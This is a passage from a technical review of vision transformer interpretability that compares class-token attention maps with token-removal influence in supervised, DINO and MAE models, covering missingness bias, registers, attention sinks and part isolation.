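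Those cases change both the network and the method of removal. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) separates the two. A small vision transformer with blacked-out patches had significantly less missingness bias than a ResNet on all three of the paper's measures, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The further reduction makes sense because a blacked-out patch, unlike a dropped one, still produces a token with a key and a value. Other tokens can attend to it, and the network may treat it as evidence for a class with black squares, such as a crossword puzzle.

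Kang and colleagues' claim that an image with a dropped token stays within the model's "natural input space" is doubtful for a network trained only on complete grids. Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images and compared ordinary classifiers' predictions with those for the full images. Most removal methods had little effect when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but the predictions drifted when more were removed. Fine-tuning on images with random patches missing greatly reduced the drift, and it then made little difference whether they blocked attention to the patches or set the pixels to zero. Training with missing patches therefore seems to matter more than the removal method, at least when many patches are missing.

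Removing one patch takes away only 0.5% of the image, so any bias should be small, but most token influences are small too. Suppose the average influence is 0.002 inside the object's box and 0.0005 outside, which gives an A-TSI (the ratio of the outside average to the inside average) of 0.25. If the gap left in the grid adds 0.0005 to every patch's measured influence, the averages become 0.0025 and 0.0010, and A-TSI rises to 0.40. The ranking of patches by influence doesn't change, nor does the correlation between influence and attention within the image. But if the added amount differs from patch to patch, the ranking can change too.

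MAE's pretraining hides 75% of the patches, so missing patches are normal input for this network, at least until fine-tuning on complete images. DINO's small crops also contain fewer patches than a full image, but without gaps. MAE's influence scores may therefore contain less missingness bias than those of the supervised and DINO models.

The same training could also make the scores less informative. If a network has learned to infer hidden parts from their surroundings, removing one patch may hardly change its output. Kang and colleagues found that removing the 20 most influential patches lowered the correct class's probability by only 0.08 for MAE, compared with 0.20 for the supervised model and 0.21 for DINO. Any remaining artefacts can more easily obscure smaller influences, so it isn't clear whether masked pretraining makes MAE's scores more or less reliable overall.

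The small falls could also have other causes, such as how the final classifier converts its scores into probabilities. One test would be to fine-tune all three models on images with missing patches, as Covert and colleagues did with theirs, and measure the influences again. If the models then differed less, unequal training with missing patches would be a good explanation for the original differences.

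### A check with noise

Kang and colleagues checked their removal-based indices against one based on added noise. They used 4,375 images from 20 ImageNet classes in which people had marked the object. For each image, they added random noise to the object and measured how far the correct class's probability fell, then did the same for the background. They divided the fall from background noise by the fall from object noise. Like A-TSI, the resulting index exceeds 1 when the background matters more.

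Kang and colleagues counted the two indices as agreeing if both were above 1 or neither was. With A-TSI, the indices agreed on 59.5% of images for the supervised model, 79.5% for DINO and 65.8% for MAE. With M-TSI, which compares the highest influence outside the object with the highest inside, they agreed on 62.9%, 77.3% and 67.0%, respectively. Kang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches give broadly consistent results.

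The percentages are less impressive than they look, because two unrelated indices can agree often if both are usually below 1. If a share $a$ of images exceeds 1 on one index and a share $b$ on the other, and the two are independent, they agree on a share

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of images. On correctly classified ImageNet images, DINO's A-TSI was usually well below 1, so values above 1 must be rare. Suppose that 2% of images exceed 1 on A-TSI and 20% on the noise index. Agreement by chance would then be 78.8%, almost the same as the observed 79.5%. For the supervised model, shares of 6% and 40% would give 58.8% by chance, compared with the observed 59.5%.

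These shares are invented, and Kang and colleagues may have found more agreement than chance would produce, but the percentages alone can't show it. DINO's higher percentage may mean only that background noise seldom harms its predictions more than object noise does. A correlation between the indices would be more informative, as would Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

Some disagreement between the two indices is also inevitable, because A-TSI compares averages per patch while the noise index compares the effects of damaging whole regions. If an object covers 40 patches with an average influence of 0.002, and the background covers 156 patches with an average of 0.0006, A-TSI is 0.3. But the influences add up to 0.080 for the object and 0.094 for the background, a ratio of about 1.2. The noise index could easily exceed 1 for this image even if both measurements were correct.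 Noise also has its own version of missingness bias, since a network may react to the speckles.

### Can unreliable influence scores explain the supervised result?

The supervised model has the lowest agreement with the noise index and, on A-TSI, the weakest correlation between attention and removal. Perhaps attention looks poor for this model because the influence scores it is judged against are less reliable.

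Measurement error does lower correlations. If only a share $\rho$ of the variance in one index reflects what it should measure, and the rest is unrelated error, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \sqrt{\rho}\; r_{\text{true}}$$

Error in the supervised model's removal index could account for the whole gap between its A-TSI correlation of 0.228 and DINO's 0.806 only if $\rho$ were about 0.08, even assuming DINO's index contained no error. In that case, 92% of the variance between images would be error, which is hard to believe when each measurement removes only one patch. If half the variance were error, the true correlation would be 0.32, still far below DINO's.

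Redundancy is a more serious possibility, because it causes systematic errors that this formula doesn't cover. The ImageNette results suggest that it affects supervised models a good deal. But it could explain the gap only if it distorted the supervised model's scores more than DINO's, and there is little sign of that. When Kang and colleagues removed the 20 most influential patches instead of one, the fall in probability grew by similar amounts in the two models. This is weak evidence, because a ranking by single-patch influence tends to miss patches that can replace one another.

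Deleting patches in order of attention would help to explain DINO's lead. Kang and colleagues ran deletion tests on all three models with patches ranked by token influence and by GradCAM, but not by attention. If attention identified patches that matter jointly about as well in the supervised model as in DINO, much of DINO's lead would come from using single-patch removal as the standard. If DINO stayed well ahead, the attention maps themselves would more likely explain it.

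## How attention differs between supervised, DINO and MAE models, and what that explains

In the last layer, the class token's attention tends to follow the main object in DINO models, spreads over most of the image in MAE models, and concentrates on a few scattered patches with no obvious connection to the object in supervised models. These patterns fit the results of Kang and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between attention and the effect of removing a token for DINO, and mostly much weaker correlations for the other two models. The cause of this difference isn't established, because no published experiment seems to have tested any explanation against the correlations themselves. Differences between the classifiers could account for MAE's low correlation, but probably not for the supervised model's.

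### Average maps from 5,000 photographs

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022), the broadest comparison of attention patterns, examined six ViT-B/16 networks: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT. MoCo-v3 learns from different views of the same image, as DINO does, and BEiT learns by filling in hidden patches, as MAE does. For each head and layer, the study averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 50 classes. Only the supervised network had trained on ImageNet labels, so the DINO and MAE maps show the attention that label-free training produces.

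In the later layers of DINO and MoCo-v3, the average attention maps of most heads have a blob in the centre. Photographers usually put the object there, so the blob could mean either that the heads follow objects or that they favour the centre. Maps of single images suggest that the heads follow objects, because the attention tends to line up with the object wherever it is. MAE and BEiT have more varied average maps, which Walmer and colleagues attribute to the need to reconstruct every part of the image.

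In the supervised network and CLIP, by contrast, a few scattered positions receive most of the attention from the middle layers onwards, and the same positions recur across heads and layers. Walmer and colleagues call these "Sparse Repeating Patterns" and see no spatial meaning in them. The positions change from image to image, and the patch tokens attend to them as well. In some photographs, the object is still faintly visible in the attention maps alongside the pattern.

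Walmer and colleagues also compared the maps with object outlines. Like Caron and colleagues, they kept the patches that hold 60% of a map's weight, then plotted the overlap for the best head in each layer. In all six networks the overlap levelled off between the third and sixth layers. It then dropped in the supervised network and CLIP, at about the depth where the scattered patterns appear. MAE's best heads matched the outlines about as well as DINO's, which is surprisingly good given that no loss trains MAE's class token. But this result is for single heads, and an average over twelve heads could be much vaguer.

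They also compared the contents of the skip connection with the output of attention, using a score that is high when inputs with similar vectors in one also have similar vectors in the other. In the late layers, the two remained similar in DINO but diverged in the supervised network and CLIP. If DINO's last attention step mostly adds more of what the network has already gathered, its attention map might also indicate roughly where the earlier information came from. A supervised network's last map would then reflect only the different information added late. This is speculative, because the score compares the information, not where in the image it came from.

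### How evenly MAE spreads its attention

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues, in *Beyond [cls]*, replaced pictures with two numbers per layer. One is the share of attention that the class token gives to itself. The other is the entropy of the rest, which measures how evenly the class token spreads it over the patches:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{196} a'_j \ln a'_j$$

Here $a'_j$ is the weight on patch $j$ after rescaling the patch weights to sum to one. An even spread gives the maximum of about 5.28, and attention to a single patch gives 0. They computed both numbers on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for MAE and for three joint-embedding models (DINO, MoCo-v3 and iBOT), which learn to give similar outputs for different views of the same image.

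MAE's class token gives around 40–50% of its attention to itself. In the joint-embedding models this share is much lower, and it shrinks in the deeper layers as the class token takes in more from the patches. MAE also spreads the rest of its attention more evenly. The entropy, averaged over all heads and layers, is 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, equivalent to even spreads over 153 and 110 patches respectively.

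In a further experiment, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tested whether the attended patches were useful. They froze MAE, averaged its final patch tokens using different attention maps as weights, and trained a linear classifier on the result. One map came from DINO, and another came from a small selector trained alongside the classifier to weight the patches.

| Weights for MAE's patch tokens | Entropy | Patches in an equally wide even spread | ImageNet accuracy |
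|---|---|---|---|
| MAE's class token, last layer, heads averaged | 5.14 | 171 | 67.8% |
| MAE's class token, most selective head in the last layer | 4.77 | 118 | 66.3% |
| DINO's class token, last layer, heads averaged | 4.89 | 133 | 70.9% |
| Trained selector | 4.80 | 122 | 71.6% |

MAE's most selective head is more concentrated than DINO's averaged map, yet it gave the worst accuracy in the table. Low entropy means that attention is concentrated, but possibly on the wrong patches. DINO's map improved accuracy by about 3 points even though it came from a different network, so it evidently marks patches that are useful for recognising the image in general. These may not be the patches that DINO's own predictions depend on.

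MAE's attention map contains more information than its usual description, "almost uniform", suggests. Suppose an object covers 60 patches and a map has only two levels, one for the object and one for the background. An entropy of 4.89 then means that each object patch gets about six times as much attention as each background patch. With MAE's entropy of 5.14, it still gets about three times as much. A-TSI, the average score outside the object's box divided by the average inside, would be 0.16 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

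Real maps are less regular than this, and some of the unevenness in MAE's attention surely has nothing to do with the object. But its attention does locate objects to some extent. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues drew boxes from the maps and scored them against ImageNet's own boxes. MAE's class token scored 53.3 out of 100, and the trained selector scored 59.4. A fairly flat map can therefore still rank many object patches above the background, which would explain why MAE's attention was a good substitute for the hand-drawn box but a poor one for token removal.

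These measurements don't include a network trained on labels from the start. The scattered patterns Walmer and colleagues saw suggest that a supervised model's late attention is highly concentrated. If so, entropy alone can't explain the order of the three models, because the supervised model would resemble DINO in concentration but has the lowest A-TSI correlation on both image sets.

### What fine-tuning changes

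Kang and colleagues probably used a fine-tuned MAE model, so measurements of MAE before fine-tuning may not apply to theirs. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on ImageNet labels, using a classifier that reads the class token, and repeated their analysis. The entropy of the class token's attention fell to about the level of the joint-embedding models, and the class token's attention to itself rose even further. They suspect that the class token shifts attention from irrelevant patches to itself.

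If the MAE model in the ImageNet comparison had the same kind of fine-tuning, its class token was about as selective as DINO's. Yet its A-TSI correlation on the correctly classified images was only 0.33, against 0.81 for DINO. In that case, selective attention would not be enough for a high correlation.

The other likely possibility is that the classifier averaged the patch tokens. The label loss would then not depend on which patches the class token attends to in the last layer. The class token's attention map would still change, because the loss adjusts the query and key matrices that the class token shares with the patches. It is unclear whether the map would become more selective, and nobody appears to have measured this.

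Patch tokens behave differently from the class token. In MAE, each patch attends more to itself and to fewer other patches than in the joint-embedding models. Less mixing of information between patches should make the last attention map easier to interpret, so this difference alone should give MAE a higher correlation than DINO. Fine-tuning reduces the patches' attention to themselves to about the level of the joint-embedding models, which would remove this advantage but not reverse it. Mixing between patches, as far as attention weights can measure it, is therefore a poor explanation for MAE's low correlation.

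### Object information stored in background patches

A recent theory of supervised vision transformers could explain why attention and token removal disagree, if they do. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that these networks use background patches as a convenient place to represent the whole image, which they call lazy aggregation. Labels describe the whole image, background patches are numerous, and the network can pass information between any two patches, so training does little to keep information about the object in the object's own patches.

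Their evidence comes from a similarity score and not from attention weights. The score for patch $j$ is the cosine of the angle between its final token $x_j$ and the final class token $x_{\text{cls}}$:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{x_j \cdot x_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert x_j \rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{cls}} \rVert}$$

They then checked how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box, using ImageNet images with a single labelled object. It did in 42.7% of images for a supervised ViT-B/16 and in about 45% for DINO. For ResNets, which have no attention layers, the figures were 68.4% with supervised training and 71.1% with DINO. A random patch would also land in the box fairly often, because more than a fifth of the validation images have a box that covers over 80% of the patches. The transformers' results might therefore be close to chance.

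A masking test gives stronger evidence. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce the supervised model's accuracy and raised it by up to 1.2 points. Hiding 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar, cut accuracy by up to 60%. Both orders hide the same number of patches, so hiding alone can't explain the difference.

In the background patches that Shi and colleagues describe as shortcuts, the tokens have probably taken in information about the object from other patches, and the network can do without them when they are missing. If the patches' original content, such as the water behind a bird, were important evidence, hiding it in the masking test would have harmed the predictions.

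This mechanism could easily produce a misleading attention map. Suppose that by the last layer a patch of sky holds a summary of the dog beside it, and the class token attends to that patch. The map would highlight the sky, even though removing that patch from the input would hardly change the prediction, because the dog would still be visible and the network could store the summary elsewhere. The dog's own patches may get little attention, although removing them would change the prediction a great deal.

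Two of their experiments support the proposed causes. Training with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%, raised the proportion of top patches inside the box from 44% to 52%. In a smaller network, limiting every layer's attention to nearby patches raised that proportion from 50.1% to 59.8%. But accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55% in the first experiment and from 72.3% to 63.9% in the second, so it's hard to tell how much of the change comes from removing a shortcut.

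The theory explains DINO's lead less well. By the top-patch measure, DINO is barely better than the supervised model. Another measure in the same paper compares all patches above a similarity threshold with the object's outline, and on it a small DINO network scores 47.7 and a supervised one of the same size scores 29.5. The two results are compatible if DINO's most similar patch is often off the object while most of its other high-scoring patches are on it. How clearly lazy aggregation separates the two training methods therefore depends on the measure used.

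Similarity to the class token is also a poor guide to attention. Attention depends on queries and keys computed from the tokens that enter a layer, whereas similarity is measured between the tokens that leave the last layer. In the deletion tests by Covert and colleagues, removing patches in order of a supervised model's last-layer attention lowered its predictions much faster than removing them at random. In the masking test, removing the patches most similar to the class token did no harm. These results would be very hard to reconcile if attention and similarity ranked the patches alike. Shi and colleagues write that the class token "attends predominantly to background patches", but their measurements don't show this.

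### Separation before the attention step

Attention processes the class token and the patches in the same way, but the networks learn to represent them differently. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the tokens were to one another before and after each operation in a layer, averaging over 1,000 images. The attention step makes the class token and the patches more alike. The normalisation just before the next attention step makes them less alike again, with an average similarity close to zero or negative. The patches remain similar to one another throughout.

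Normalisation can do this because the two kinds of token use different dimensions of their vectors, and the network learns a separate scaling for each dimension. The effect is strongest in the first layers and near the end of the network.

The separation between class and patch tokens appears in both the self-supervised DINOv2 and the supervised DeiT III, so it probably isn't what makes DINO's attention agree with token-removal influence. Marouani and colleagues did not examine the original DINO or MAE, however. The separation also doesn't imply that the class token attends little to the patches, because separate learned maps turn tokens into queries and keys, and two dissimilar tokens can still produce a high attention score.

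Their experiments show that two networks can classify almost equally well while their patch tokens differ in how well they describe their own places in the image. The researchers gave the class token its own normalisation in every layer of a large DINOv2 network, and its own query, key and value maps in the first third of the layers. The patch tokens became more useful for dividing images into labelled regions, with an average gain of about 2 points on three benchmarks, while ImageNet accuracy went from 85.4% to 85.2%. Similar accuracy in two models is therefore no reason to expect attention to agree equally well with removal in each.

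### Does DINO's loss teach the class token where to look?

The most direct explanation of DINO's high correlation is that matching different crops of a photograph trains its class token to select useful patches. MAE's loss doesn't require this. The entropy measurements and the experiment applying DINO's attention map to MAE's patches both fit this explanation.

A loss on the class token isn't enough to make attention correlate strongly with token-removal influence. Supervised training also applies its loss there, yet the last-layer attention maps look scattered and the correlation is weak. The explanation must therefore involve something specific to matching different views, as DINO does. A supervised network may finish collecting information from the patches in its middle layers and use the later ones to decide between classes. Walmer and colleagues suggest something similar to explain the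 scattered patterns. A network that has to match views may need information from the patches through the last layer.

If this version is right, attention maps from around the fifth layer of the supervised model should agree with token-removal influence better than maps from the twelfth, because the maps overlap more with objects before the scattered patterns appear. Agreement should decline less in DINO. Anyone who already has the token influences can test this with one additional run per image, since a single run produces the attention maps for every layer.

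The explanation also predicts that MoCo-v3 and iBOT should have high correlations like DINO's, if all three use the same kind of classifier. Checkpoints from a single DINO training run would be even more informative, because the architecture and data would stay the same. If learning to select patches is the cause, the correlation should rise as the class token's attention concentrates on objects. If the correlation is already high before then, something else must produce it.

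### Two maps that follow the same object

The indices of Kang and colleagues compare only the box with its surroundings, so DINO's correlation could be high merely because its attention and its token influence are both higher on the object. DINO depends on the object more than the other two models do, and the studies of attention show that its class token tends to attend to the object.

Imprecise boxes could then explain much of the correlation between the attention and influence indices. Suppose an object covers 40 patches, with an average score of 1 on the object and 0.1 elsewhere. If the box fits the object exactly, A-TSI is 0.10. If the box covers only half of the object, the other 20 patches, which have the same average score, fall outside it and A-TSI rises to 0.20. An imprecise box raises the index for both the attention map and the influence map, even if they peak on different parts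 of the object, so the two indices would rise and fall together across many images.

This effect would be weaker in a model whose attention or influence doesn't follow the object closely. The supervised model fits this explanation, because attention in its late layers is scattered and its predictions depend more on the background. MAE fits it less well, because its attention somewhat favours objects, though the background may still add enough variation to hide the effect.

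This explanation has the easiest decisive test, correlating the two maps only within the box. The correlation there should be near zero if the maps match only because both have high values on the object, and clearly positive if they agree beyond that.

Another test would use one model's attention maps to predict another model's removal influences. If following the object is all that matters, DINO's attention should predict the supervised model's removal-based index considerably better than the supervised model's own attention does, and perhaps about as well as it predicts DINO's index. If DINO's attention predicted only DINO's influences well, the link would be specific to that network, which would be much better evidence that attention can replace removal. The test is imperfect because the three models depend on the object to different degrees, but it needs no new runs.

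### Differences between the classifiers

The comparison may have measured differences between classifiers as well as between training objectives. The official code makes this quite likely, because DINO's linear classifier for ViT-B/16 uses the class token and the averaged patch tokens, while MAE's fine-tuning script uses only the averaged patch tokens by default. The classifier's input can also vary within one method. The instructions for the DINO code, *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with DINO*, leave out the option that adds the average in the commands for the smaller ViT-S, and Przewięźlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned MAE with the class token instead of the average.

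Readout could explain why MAE's correlation is low, but not why the supervised model's is well below DINO's. If readout were the main cause, the class token's last-layer attention should agree best with removal when the classifier reads only the class token, less well when it reads both the class token and the averaged patches, and worst when it reads only the averaged patches. A supervised ViT built like the original one reads only the class token, so it would rank first. Under the official settings, DINO would rank second and MAE last.

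Fine-tuning could matter more for the difference between DINO and the supervised model. If the DINO network was frozen, labels had no effect on its attention map, whereas they shaped every layer of the supervised model. Training on labels might cause the scattered patterns. CLIP has them too, and Walmer and colleagues group its captions with labels as explicit supervision. If so, fine-tuning DINO on labels should lower its correlation. The fine-tuned MAE network is a partial comparison. Its class token became more selective, but Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured entropy, not whether scattered patterns appeared.

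An experiment could settle this by varying the readout and fine-tuning independently. For both DINO and MAE, one would train a classifier on the class token and another on the averaged patches, each with the network frozen and with fine-tuning. These eight classifiers would be compared with a supervised model using each readout. If the correlations depend mainly on the readout or on fine-tuning, DINO and MAE should give similar correlations whenever their classifiers match. If DINO's correlations remain much higher in every matched pair, its original training is the more likely cause.

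Measuring the correlations on 1,000 images would take 197,000 runs per classifier, or about ten minutes at the speed Caron and colleagues reported for this architecture. The fine-tuning would take longer. The sampling error would be roughly 0.01 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.03 for one of 0.3, or somewhat more if a few images have extreme values. Errors of that size are easily small enough to detect a gap like the one between DINO and MAE.

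### Robust features from distillation

Kang and colleagues believe that DINO depends less on the background because its student-and-teacher training "mostly transfers robust and useful features" from one network to the other. They did not propose this to explain why DINO's attention correlates with token-removal influence. Explaining that also requires assuming that a network with robust features directs its last-layer attention to them.

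The word "transfers" is also somewhat misleading here. In ordinary distillation, the teacher has already finished training, so the student can inherit the teacher's strengths. DINO's teacher is a moving average of the student, so it has no independent source of robust features, although averaging may filter out some of the student's unstable ones. The robustness could at least as plausibly come from the different crops of each photograph, because the student can't match the teacher by using details that appear in only one crop.

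The attention maps provide little evidence that distillation plays a special role. MoCo-v3 produces the same centred blobs as DINO, but it learns by picking out the matching view of an image from among views of other images. However, like DINO, it also uses a second network that is a moving average of the first, so the evidence can't separate the effect of this network from the effect of matching views.

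Separating the effects of distillation and view matching would require training matched networks on the same crops, with and without a moving-average teacher, using a loss that works in both cases. If distillation is responsible, the networks without a teacher should depend more on the background, and their attention should agree less with removal influence. If both groups resemble DINO, view matching would be the better explanation. It would also help to measure background dependence and agreement with removal separately, since a network could depend mainly on the object while its last-layer attention is concentrated elsewhere.

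## Experiments that alter the network: registers, skip connections and mixing between patches

An attention map can look clean and still leave out most of what a network's output depends on. Researchers have shown this by altering trained networks, for instance by blocking part of the attention in the last layer or stopping patches from exchanging information. The problem is worst in the largest DINOv2 models. In smaller ones, the last attention step contributes much more, but by then the patch tokens also carry a lot of information about other patches. None of these experiments directly compares class-token attention with token influence, but they test several of the conditions under which the two should agree.

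### Background patches used as storage

In the largest DINOv2 network, about 2% of the patch tokens end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) calls these high-norm tokens, since a vector's norm is its length. They usually lie in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours, and the network seems to reuse them to store information about the whole image. A linear classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one high-norm token, against 17.1% from one ordinary patch token. A token's position in the grid was much harder to predict from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones.

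Such tokens often show up on an attention map as isolated bright patches, but they are likely to have little influence, because their original content was redundant and the network can probably store the information elsewhere. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, masked the patch that drew the most attention partway through a large CLIP network. Another patch took over its role, and when they masked that one too, a third did. The network would probably also find a substitute if the patches were dropped before the first layer, as in a measurement of token influence, though they didn't test this.

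A few of these patches can badly distort the indices of Kang and colleagues. Suppose an object covers 60 of the 196 patches, and each object patch gets four times as much attention as a background patch. A-TSI, the average score outside the object's box divided by the average inside, is 0.25. If four background patches then take 30% of the attention while the other 192 keep their proportions, and therefore their ranking, A-TSI rises to 0.54. M-TSI, which compares the highest scores, rises from 0.25 to about 10.

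This might partly explain why attention replaced removal so much better in DINO than in the supervised model. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in the original DINO, but found them in base-size networks trained on labels (DeiT III) and on captions (OpenCLIP). Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that DINO lacks them and found them in an even smaller DeiT III network. They also found that in the large DINOv2, a patch could dominate the attention map even though its vector had an ordinary length, so checking the norms isn't enough to rule out a distorted map.

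High-norm tokens are unlikely to fully explain the supervised model's low correlations. Bright background patches should damage M-TSI more than A-TSI, yet on correctly classified images the model's correlation was slightly higher for M-TSI (0.31) than for A-TSI (0.23), though box size may have raised the M-TSI figure. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to test the tokens' role by editing the activity of the neurons that create them, without retraining the network. If the supervised model's correlation rose sharply after such an edit, the tokens would be responsible for the low value.

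### What a peak of attention does

A patch that draws attention from many tokens at once is called an attention sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks that look identical on an attention map can have two different functions. Some let a head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no update to make can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Other sinks broadcast information. Their value vectors have a normal size, and every token that attends to them receives much the same update.

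Fesser and colleagues altered both sorts of sink in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final patch tokens changed. For the do-nothing sinks, setting the value vector to zero made little difference, but removing attention to the sink was disruptive. The single-layer formula suggests that this is because blocking a token redistributes its weight among the others. If the sink held 0.9 of the weight, every other weight grows tenfold. The sink therefore strongly affects the calculation, although it supplies no evidence from its patch.

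Removing a broadcasting sink also changed the output substantially. Replacing its value vector with one from another photograph had a much smaller effect, so in the tested heads the broadcast is largely the same for every image. A bright patch produced by either kind of sink would be a poor guide to which parts of a photograph support its label. In the giant DINOv2, do-nothing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in the deeper layers, so broadcasting is the more likely problem for a last-layer map. However, these tests measured changes in patch tokens, not class probabilities.

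### Registers and cleaner maps

To remove the high-norm patches, Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to store global information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and that the network discards at the end. After training with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's attention maps, but they used four. Registers also improved a method that finds objects from patch features. With DINOv2, it located an object correctly in 55.4% of PASCAL VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%, although with OpenCLIP it did slightly worse than before.

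Registers don't guarantee a clean map, though. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, the November 2026 study that found artefacts in the maps of DeiT III, CLIP and DINOv2, the map from a network trained with registers and an additional loss still had a single bright patch in the top-left corner.

The study also trained DINOv2 with registers at three sizes and measured how well the head-averaged maps overlapped with object outlines. The overlap was 68.3% for the base network, 63.7% for the large one and 63.4% for the giant one. The giant network's maps are only a little worse than the base network's by this measure, but the difference between small and large networks is much greater when the maps are judged by what the output depends on.

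### Clean maps that miss most of the output

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) studies the public DINOv2 models with registers in four sizes, small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). In the last layer of the small and base models, the class token attends mostly to patches. In the large and giant models it attends more to the registers, and for some images the giant model almost ignores the patches.

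Attention to registers might not matter if their value vectors were small or repeated what the patches already supplied. Lappe and Giese therefore changed the last layer so that the class token could attend only to the patches, or only to the registers, and compared each result with the normal output. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar every pair of images looks in each version of the output and checks whether the two sets of similarities match. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two versions of the output for the same images, with the average over images subtracted, then

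$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

The patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly in the small and base models but matched it poorly in the large and giant models. In the giant model, the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. A simple classifier fitted to the full output also did badly on the patch-only output of the large and giant models.

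For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looks clean, but the patch-based output and the full output have a cosine similarity of −0.0092. The two vectors are almost at right angles, so the features gathered according to the map point in a direction almost unrelated to that of the full output. Lappe and Giese say that not every image is this extreme.

The breakdown across many images is stronger evidence than the example. If the registers added the same large vector to every image, the cosine in the example could be close to zero even though the patches supplied everything that distinguishes one image from another. The results of Fesser and colleagues make this a realistic possibility. The breakdown avoids this problem because CKA first subtracts the average over images, which removes any constant vector.

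Setting parts of a network to zero can exaggerate their importance in a similar way. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) zeroed the registers of the small DINOv2, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.3% to 48.4%. When they replaced the registers with average registers, matched noise or registers from other images, accuracy stayed within about one point of normal. The base model behaved the same way. Networks of these sizes evidently need plausible registers, but not the specific contents computed for the image. This fits Lappe and Giese's finding that patch-only output matches full output well.

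Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, got a different result in the small model. Replacing one register with an average hardly changed the network's final representation, but replacing a second lowered its cosine similarity to the original by about 0.5. The reason for the conflict isn't clear, but Varma and colleagues intervened around layer 8, while Parodi and colleagues inserted layer-specific averages after every layer. Parodi and colleagues also checked three kinds of replacement on several tasks, so their result seems more reliable. Neither group tested the large or giant model, where the dependence on registers should be greatest.

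### Skip connections in models without registers

The class token can store global information itself and carry it past the last attention step through the skip connection, so leaving out the registers doesn't solve the problem. Lappe and Giese tested this in the original DINOv2 models by comparing the length of the vector that the patches contribute in the last layer with that of the vector carried over by the skip connection. Both were substantial in the small, base and large models, but the carried-over vector dominated in the giant model.

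The way the class token changes across layers is consistent with this. In the three smaller models, it changes sharply in the last layer. In the giant model, it is already very close to its final state one layer earlier, so the last attention step makes only small corrections, and the attention map reflects those corrections.

Length is a crude measure of importance. Lappe and Giese found that a few extreme dimensions dominate the giant model's registers. Until a normalising step shrinks those dimensions, registers from different images look nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But when Lappe and Giese repeated the CKA comparison, the patch-only output again failed to represent the full output in the larger models.

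They suspect that very large networks have spare capacity and complete most of their computation before the last layer. That is plausible, but they tested only the DINOv2 family, so the size at which supervised or MAE networks would have the same problem is unknown.

Being a DINO model is therefore not enough reason to trust a network's attention map. Kang and colleagues found their correlation of 0.8 in the original DINO at base size, which has no high-norm tokens or registers. At that size, DINOv2 also still draws much of its output from the patches in the last layer. The giant DINOv2 differs in all the ways that should matter. Even for the small and base models, the test shows only that the patches together supply the output of the last attention step, not that the most attended patches are the most influential.

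### Stopping parts from exchanging information

Mixing between patches is harder to study because networks that mix less usually differ in other ways too. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) controlled it directly in *Keeping Parts Honest*. Their classifier, built on the giant DINOv2 with registers, divides a bird into up to six parts and computes how much each part contributes to the class score. They removed each part from the photograph and checked whether its computed contribution predicted the effect.

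They ran this classifier with full attention, where every patch can exchange information with every other, and with isolated parts, where each part goes through the network alone. (The more elaborate versions also add separate terms for pairs of parts.)

| Network | Attention | Rank correlation with removal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Full | 0.53 | 89.9% |
| Frozen | Isolated parts | 0.85 | 89.2% |
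| Fine-tuned | Full | 0.31 | 92.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Isolated parts | 0.90 | 91.9% |

Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.94 for the final model instead of 0.90, a difference too small to affect the argument.

This is causal evidence because Tomczyk and colleagues changed the mixing itself. The frozen pair gives the clearest evidence because both versions use the same pretrained weights and the same division into parts. The rise from 0.53 to 0.85 therefore comes from blocking the exchange, apart from any difference in the small classifier trained on top. In the fine-tuned pair, further training also adapted each network to its own conditions.

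Some of the improvement follows from the design, because removing a part can't alter the other parts' contributions if each contribution depends on one part alone. The low figures under full attention are therefore more informative. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part's pixels with the average colour, the part still kept 86% of its original evidence on average in the fine-tuned network with full attention, and most of that must have come from elsewhere in the image. With isolated parts, the figure was 6%.

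The version fine-tuned under full attention had a lower correlation, 0.31 instead of 0.53. The two versions differ in a few other ways, but the drop suggests that training on labels can make patch tokens less local. This is relevant to the comparison by Kang and colleagues if their DINO network was fine-tuned.

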